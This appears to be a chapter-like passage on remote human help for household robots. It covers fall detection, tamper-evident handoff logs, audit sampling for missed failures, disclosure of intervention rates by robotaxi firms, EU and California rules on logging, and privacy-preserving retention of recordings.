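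Robots that ask people aloud whether they are all right before calling an operator prevent most needless calls. Suppose that in a year, the robots in 100 homes find people on the floor 10,000 times for harmless reasons, such as yoga or a game with the baby, and mistake 200 of these for falls. They also detect 19 of 20 real falls. If the robots called without asking, operators would get 219 calls, fewer than one in ten of them about a real fall. If the robots asked first and 90% of the people who were fine said so, 20 false alarms would remain alongside the 19 real falls. Each household would then have about one needless call every five years.

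Bathrooms are harder because residents are most likely to have closed them to operators, and wet floors make falls more likely. When the company sets up the robot, it should ask about this separately from all other permissions: "If you fall in the bathroom and don't answer me, may an operator look?" If the resident says no, the robot should telephone a neighbour or an ambulance without sending pictures. It only has to report the address and that someone on the floor isn't answering. If she never made a choice, the robot should make the same call at once and let the operator see a silhouette, then the full picture if the silhouette doesn't show whether she is breathing.

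The operator shouldn't try to lift the woman, since a robot could easily make an injured neck or hip worse. The operator can talk to her through the speaker, move a chair out of the way and open the front door for the paramedics. The operator's access to the bathroom should end when the paramedics arrive. The company may need to keep a record of what the operator did, but the video should never become training data.

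## Handoff logs and how to audit them

A handoff log is a time-stamped record of each request for help, what the operator saw and did, and what happened next. Suppose an owner finds a chipped wine glass and knows only that her robot called an operator that afternoon. The company needs the log to find out whether the robot chipped the glass while the operator was steering, or while the software was in control before or after that. Outsiders also need these logs to check a company's claims about how often its robots need help.

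### What an entry should contain

The table gives the main fields of one entry, with illustrative values for a fork stuck in a cutlery basket.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Policy 4.2.1, failure detector 2.0 | Whether failures began with an update |
| Trigger and score | Two failed grasps; estimated chance of failure 34% | Whether the robot had a reason to call |
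| Threshold in force | Two failed grasps, or a 6% chance of failure | Whether the robot followed its own rule |
| Shown to the operator | Live view cropped to the rack, five-second replay of the hands, "fork caught in basket" | What she could have known |
| Delays | 20.3 s until she connected; 0.4 s round trip while she steered | Whether her commands came too late |
| Commands | 1,920 hand positions; one pull capped at 20 newtons | Whether the robot did what she told it to do |
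| Consent | Resident agreed aloud to a view of the dishwasher; no use for training | Whether she was allowed to look |
| Outcome | Fork freed, next grasp succeeded, no damage reported within a week | Whether the handoff worked |

Each log entry should include the risk threshold for calling a remote human, because that threshold changes. A robot that normally calls at a 6% risk might wait for 30% when somebody in the kitchen is undressed, so an auditor can't tell from the risk score alone whether the robot should have called.

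The entry also needs a timeline of who had control.

| Time | Event | In control |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04:10.0 | The second grasp fails and the robot lets go | Software |
| 19:04:16.2 | The resident agrees to a call, and the robot sends its request | Software, arms still |
| 19:04:36.5 | The operator connects and looks at the scene | Software, arms still |
| 19:04:43.0 | Her hands match the robot's, and blending begins | Both |
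| 19:04:45.0 | Blending ends | Operator |
| 19:05:23.4 | She agrees to return control, and the software passes its checks | Software |
| 19:05:31.0 | The next grasp succeeds, and she disconnects | Software |

If a glass slips half a second after blending begins, three-quarters of the command still comes from the robot, so the log should record the robot's and the human's shares of the command as well as the word "both".

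Robotaxi and truck companies already record some of this information. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and it links the session to the specialist's user identity. May Mobility records every operator proposal in the vehicle's log. A household robot's log entry should start several seconds before the handoff is triggered, because the mistake that led to it may have happened earlier. The entry should also allow later additions, since a jumper may shrink an hour after the robot has closed the washing machine.

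### Clocks that agree

The robot and the operator's workstation have separate clocks, so comparing their logged times can give the wrong order of events. Suppose the robot's clock is 0.4 seconds behind the workstation's. The robot records that a glass began to slip at 19:05:00.0, and the workstation records that the operator opened her hand at 19:05:00.2. By the workstation's clock, the glass began to slip at 19:05:00.4, so her command may have caused the slip even though the slip has the earlier logged time.

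Computers usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. The robot sends a server a message at time t₁ on its own clock. The server notes when the message arrives, t₂, and when it replies, t₃, and the robot notes when the reply arrives, t₄. The robot's clock is then slow by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄))/2

If the four times are 10.000, 10.450, 10.451 and 10.101 seconds, the result is 0.4 seconds. The formula is accurate only if messages take equally long in both directions. Motional told Markey's office that its delays were 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other. Delays that uneven would put the correction off by 110 milliseconds.

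Each log entry should state how large the clock error could be, and nobody should assign blame based on a time difference smaller than that. The robot should also number its events so that a clock correction can't change their apparent order.

### Making later edits visible

A company that faces a claim for damages has a reason to alter its log. Chained hashes make this detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different code. In a chain, the function's input for each entry includes the previous entry's code:

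hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a toy hash chain, each entry is a number. Its code is found by multiplying the previous code by seven, adding the entry, and keeping the last two digits, with zero as the starting code. The entries 12, 45 and 30 then have the codes 12, 29 and 33. If someone changes 45 to 44, the codes become 12, 28 and 26, so the edit to the second entry also changes the third code. Real hash functions are far more complicated, and nobody should be able to find a different entry with the same code.

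The chain alone offers little protection, because a company that holds the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every code after it. The robot should therefore send its latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor, at least once a day. If the company later edits an entry made before the code was sent, the recalculated code won't match the outsider's copy. A copy on the owner's phone would also help.

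A matching code doesn't prove that an entry was true when the robot wrote it, or that the robot wrote an entry for every call. Numbering the entries helps an auditor find missing ones. The auditor can also compare the log with the operators' work schedules and the network provider's connection records. If the company learns later that a jumper shrank, it should add a new entry that refers to the old one and leave the original unchanged.

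The chained entry should contain only the video's hash. If it contained the video itself, deleting the video at the owner's request would break the chain.

### Failures that no request reveals

Even a perfect log of requests contains no missed handoffs, because a robot that carries on and fails makes no request. The detector described earlier received 10,000 tasks, made 575 requests and missed 20 failures. The company doesn't know which 20 of the other 9,425 tasks failed.

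An auditor who reviews a random sample of 500 tasks would expect to find about one of the 20 failures (500 × 20/9,425 = 1.06), and she would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none. If she found none in a sample of n tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For 500 tasks this is 0.6%, or about 57 failures among the 9,425, nearly three times the real number. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, she would have to review about 1,300 tasks.

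### Three better places to look

The auditor can do better by focusing on tasks that came close to triggering a call. Suppose the 1,000 tasks with the highest risk scores below the threshold contain 12 of the 20 missed failures. If she reviews 400 of those tasks and 100 of the other 8,425, she can expect to find about five failures.

To estimate the total number of failures, she has to weight each one she finds by how thinly she sampled its group. A failure among the high scores counts as 2.5, because she reviewed two in five of them, and a failure among the rest counts as 84. If she finds none in the second group, its failure rate could still be about 3%, or some 250 failures. Sampling by risk score is therefore good for finding failures but worse than a simple random sample for showing that few remain. It also tends to miss confident errors, such as washing wool as cotton, because their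 risk scores are low. A company should use both kinds of sample.

Owners' complaints can reveal these confident errors, since an owner will notice a shrunken jumper whatever the robot's confidence score. But owners won't report every badly stacked plate, and they may blame the robot for a chip they made themselves. The app should make reporting easy and show owners which chores the robot did that day.

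Comparing complaints with an audit sample can also help estimate the total number of missed failures. Suppose customers report eight missed failures and an auditor finds five by sampling, two of which customers also reported. Customers therefore reported 40% of the failures the auditor found. If they reported the same share of all missed failures, the total is 20. This works only if the two methods find failures independently. Both are more likely to find an obvious failure, such as a smashed bowl, so the lists will probably overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

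Replaying old episodes through a new detector may be the most productive method. Suppose the new detector catches 12 of the 20 failures and raises false alarms on 2% of the successes. It would flag about 200 tasks for a person to review, and 12 of those would be actual failures.

| Method | Tasks a person reviews | Missed failures found, on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 500 | 1 | Finds very little |
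| Sample weighted towards high risk scores | 500 | 5 | Confident errors have low scores |
| Customer complaints | One per complaint | 8 | Owners overlook or tolerate many failures |
| Replay through a new detector | 200 | 12 | The new detector may share the old one's blind spots |

The last three rows depend on the assumptions above, and a company would have to measure its own figures. Replay requires recordings of tasks in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and households have good reason to dislike such recordings. Replay also doesn't show that an operator would have prevented the failure, since she might have mistaken the jumper for cotton too.

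### Which rates to publish

A count of requests means little without a denominator. The 20 missed handoffs are only 0.2% of the tasks without a request, but 20% of the 100 failures the robot would have had alone. A company should publish both percentages.

The next table continues the example. It assumes that operators answered 546 of the 575 requests within the time limit, that each answered call took a minute, and that the average task took ten minutes.

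| Rate | Count | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 575 requests | 10,000 tasks started | 5.75% |
| Unanswered requests | 29 requests past the time limit | 575 requests | 5% |
| Unnecessary requests | 495 that the robot would have managed alone | 575 requests | 86% |
| Missed handoffs, by task | 20 failures without a request | 9,425 tasks without a request | 0.2% |
| Missed handoffs, by failure | 20 failures without a request | 100 tasks the robot would have failed alone | 20% |
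| Operator failures | 16 failed handoffs | 546 answered requests | 3% |
| Operator's share of the work | 546 minutes in control | 100,000 minutes of work | 0.5% |

The company also has to define what counts as a task. If unloading a dishwasher takes 40 grasps and the company counts each grasp as a task, its request rate falls from 5.75% to 0.14% even though the robot is no better. Also reporting requests per hour of work would limit this trick. The company should report planned sessions separately, because a robot will rarely request help if its owner books an operator for every difficult chore.

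The log can supply the first two rows and the last one directly, but the others need human judgement. In a filing about the San Francisco power cut, Waymo pointed out that without an expert review, nobody can be certain in every case whether a stopped car needed the help it received. A company can review a random sample of requests rather than all of them. If it reviews 200 of the 575, its estimate of the unnecessary share should be within about four percentage points of the true figure. It can't count missed handoffs without an audit, so it should publish the range of its estimate and the method it used.

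Injuries and breakages should also appear separately for the software and the operators, but readers shouldn't compare the two figures directly. An operator who controls the robot 0.5% of the time and causes a quarter of the breakages may still be very good at her job, because she gets the tasks the software was about to fail.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

No robotaxi company publishes anything like this table. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to tell him how often their staff intervene. Those that gave a reason mostly cited trade secrets, although Nuro also cited security and privacy. Motional gave no reason.

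Two companies also argued that the figures would mislead. May Mobility wrote that companies measure interventions differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to its software's performance, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for common definitions. If companies reported requests sent, requests answered and answers that changed what the car did, readers could distinguish human interventions from requests the car resolved itself.

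Waymo's other figures set only a loose limit on how much help each trip gets. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which allows an average of no more than 106 seconds of an agent's time per trip. The true figure must be lower because agents wait between requests. If a request takes ten seconds, the average trip could involve anywhere from almost no requests to ten, which is too wide a range for a customer to judge how independent the cars are.

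Companies sometimes release such data under pressure. Waymo at first claimed that the number of times its cars stopped during the power cut was confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily. It still claims confidentiality for the stops in its quarterly reports to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator. The regulator didn't require detailed reports of such stops until a decision in November 2024.

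### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

An outside audit could reassure the public without revealing trade secrets. In November 2025, Waymo announced the results of TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). Over several months, the auditors reviewed training and working practices, visited a site for several days, and compared their findings with the industry's guide. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the staff's work counted as remote assistance or remote driving.

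Neither the announcement nor the letter gives rates of requests, wrong answers or missed requests, or mentions a test of whether past answers were correct. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came two months after the announcement. Staff can follow a good procedure and still make a mistake, so the error doesn't discredit the audit, but it does show why auditing procedures can't replace auditing results.

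An auditor such as TÜV SÜD could draw 300 answered requests at random and show independent reviewers the same pictures and questions the operators saw. If operators are right 98% of the time, about six of the 300 answers should be wrong. The auditor would also need to review trips on which the car sent no requests. The auditor should choose both samples, since a company could otherwise leave out its worst days.

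Tesla audits selected sessions weekly and reviews relevant remote assistance data after crashes. Internal audits like these can improve the service, but they give outsiders nothing to check.

### Crash recorders and the ethical black box

Cars and aircraft carry recorders for much the same reason that robots need logs. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires driverless test cars to have a separate recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The data must be read-only, and the company must keep it for three years. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a similar 30-second recorder for cars in commercial use.

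UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system, which is a closer match to a handoff log. It records when the lane keeping system switched on or off and when that system asked the driver to take over, so an investigator can tell who was supposed to be driving.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators can't establish why a robot caused an accident, or who was responsible, without such a record.

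| Recorder | When it stores a record | What it would miss in a home |
|---|---|---|
| California's crash recorder | At a collision | Damage without a collision, or that appears later |
| UN system for automated lane keeping | At a change of control and certain other events | Mistakes while the software stays in control |
| Ethical black box | All the time | Little, provided it stores the right data for long enough |
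| Handoff log | At a request | Missed handoffs |

A household robot needs both a handoff log and something like the ethical black box, which records continuously, because only a continuous record covers times when the robot should have handed over control but didn't. That record also captures what happens in the home, which creates a privacy problem.

Much of a handoff log can be numbers instead of video, which takes up far more space. Fifty joint positions stored as four-byte numbers 20 times a second take up about 14 megabytes an hour. Three video streams of two megabits a second take up 2.7 gigabytes an hour, almost 200 times as much. From the joint positions, grip forces and risk scores, an auditor can tell that a glass slipped and that the robot tightened its hand too late. An auditor will still sometimes need a picture, for example to see that a jumper was wool.

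### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the law firm Cooley. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

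It is uncertain whether these duties will apply to household robots. Folding laundry isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. Under the Act's original wording, AI in a product is high-risk if product laws require an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A learned program that stops the arm near a child is therefore more likely to qualify than one that folds towels. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the amended Act treats machinery as a special case, so a robot maker can't rely on the original wording.

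The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines to allow a record of interventions and of new versions of safety software, kept for five years after each upload. For safety systems that make decisions in software, manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about those decisions and keep it for a year. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies with the Regulation, so they don't give an owner a right to see who damaged something in her home.

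The Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, and a humanoid that vacuums might too, although it looks more like the industrial machinery the Regulation was written for. Robots that a cleaning company brings to customers' homes are another borderline case.

Liability law may give companies a stronger reason to keep logs. The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. It sets no minimum loss, so even a broken $40 bowl could in principle support a claim. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless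 the company proves otherwise.

Even when a company has no log to disclose, a court can presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Without a log, the company would struggle to rebut that presumption.

The timeline of control also affects which legal claim the owner may have. If the software broke the bowl, the claim may be for a defective product. If the operator broke it by steering carelessly, the claim may be for negligence, which the owner normally has to prove.

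### What US and California law requires

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance of self-driving cars, and household robots come under general consumer law. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury. If someone at the company read a log showing ten dropped kettles in a week, that could trigger the duty to report.

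California has the most detailed rules on remote operation, but they cover only vehicles on public roads. The rules took their current form on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote assistants must be trained and certified for each type of request they answer, and the company must keep a current list of each assistant's certifications. Remote assistants also need a driving licence, which can be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

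A company applying to test driverless cars must describe what makes a car request help, how quickly staff respond and what data they see. It must also give the average and maximum latency and explain how it tested the system with those delays. A household robot company could publish the same information about its robots without revealing much to competitors.

The state has replaced its reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver or the company ended autonomous driving, with monthly reports. One covers immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. The company must report how long the car stood there, whether remote assistance tried to move it, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

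These reports would reveal some of the trouble San Francisco had during the power cut, but not how often cars request help. They would also miss a car that requests help, receives a wrong answer and drives past a school bus, because the car was not immobilised. A police officer who saw this could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the state, but according to the Assembly's paper, such notices carry no specified penalty.

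### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Good logs conflict with the privacy rules in the previous section. May Mobility discards the raw data it streams to operators, which protects people in the street but limits what a reviewer can learn. If an operator wrongly answered a question about a school bus, the reviewer would want to know whether the bus's lights were visible in the operator's pictures. The company's recordings of its operators' screens may show this, but they also undo some of the privacy protection.

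A household robot company can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. The periods below are suggestions.

| Record | Where it stays | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry, without pictures or names | With the company | Ten years |
| Joint positions, forces and risk scores from every task | On the robot | 30 days |
| Video cropped to the robot's hands, from every task | On the robot, encrypted | 30 days |
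| The filtered view an operator saw | On the robot, encrypted | 30 days |
| Unfiltered video | On the robot | One day |
| Pictures of a bathroom or an undressed person | Nowhere after the call | Deleted at once, unless the person asks to keep them |

The ten years match the usual limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive. Even a log without pictures shows when people are home and how often they fall, so the company should store names and addresses separately and record everyone who looks them up.

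Keeping video for thirty days is enough if auditors don't wait for a complaint before reviewing it. Each week, an auditor can draw a sample, ask the households for the clips and record a verdict before the robots delete the video on schedule. The robot can also run a new detector on its own recordings overnight, so that a clip leaves the home only if the detector flags it and the household agrees. The company should ask households separately for permission to audit their clips and permission to use them for training. Some households will refuse audits, and they may have different problems from those that agree, so the company should publish the share that refused.

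After an injury or a claim, the company should stop automatic deletion for that incident only, tell the household, and give it a copy. The owner with the chipped glass would then have 30 days to open the app, choose that afternoon, and save the minute of video in which the robot put the glass away.
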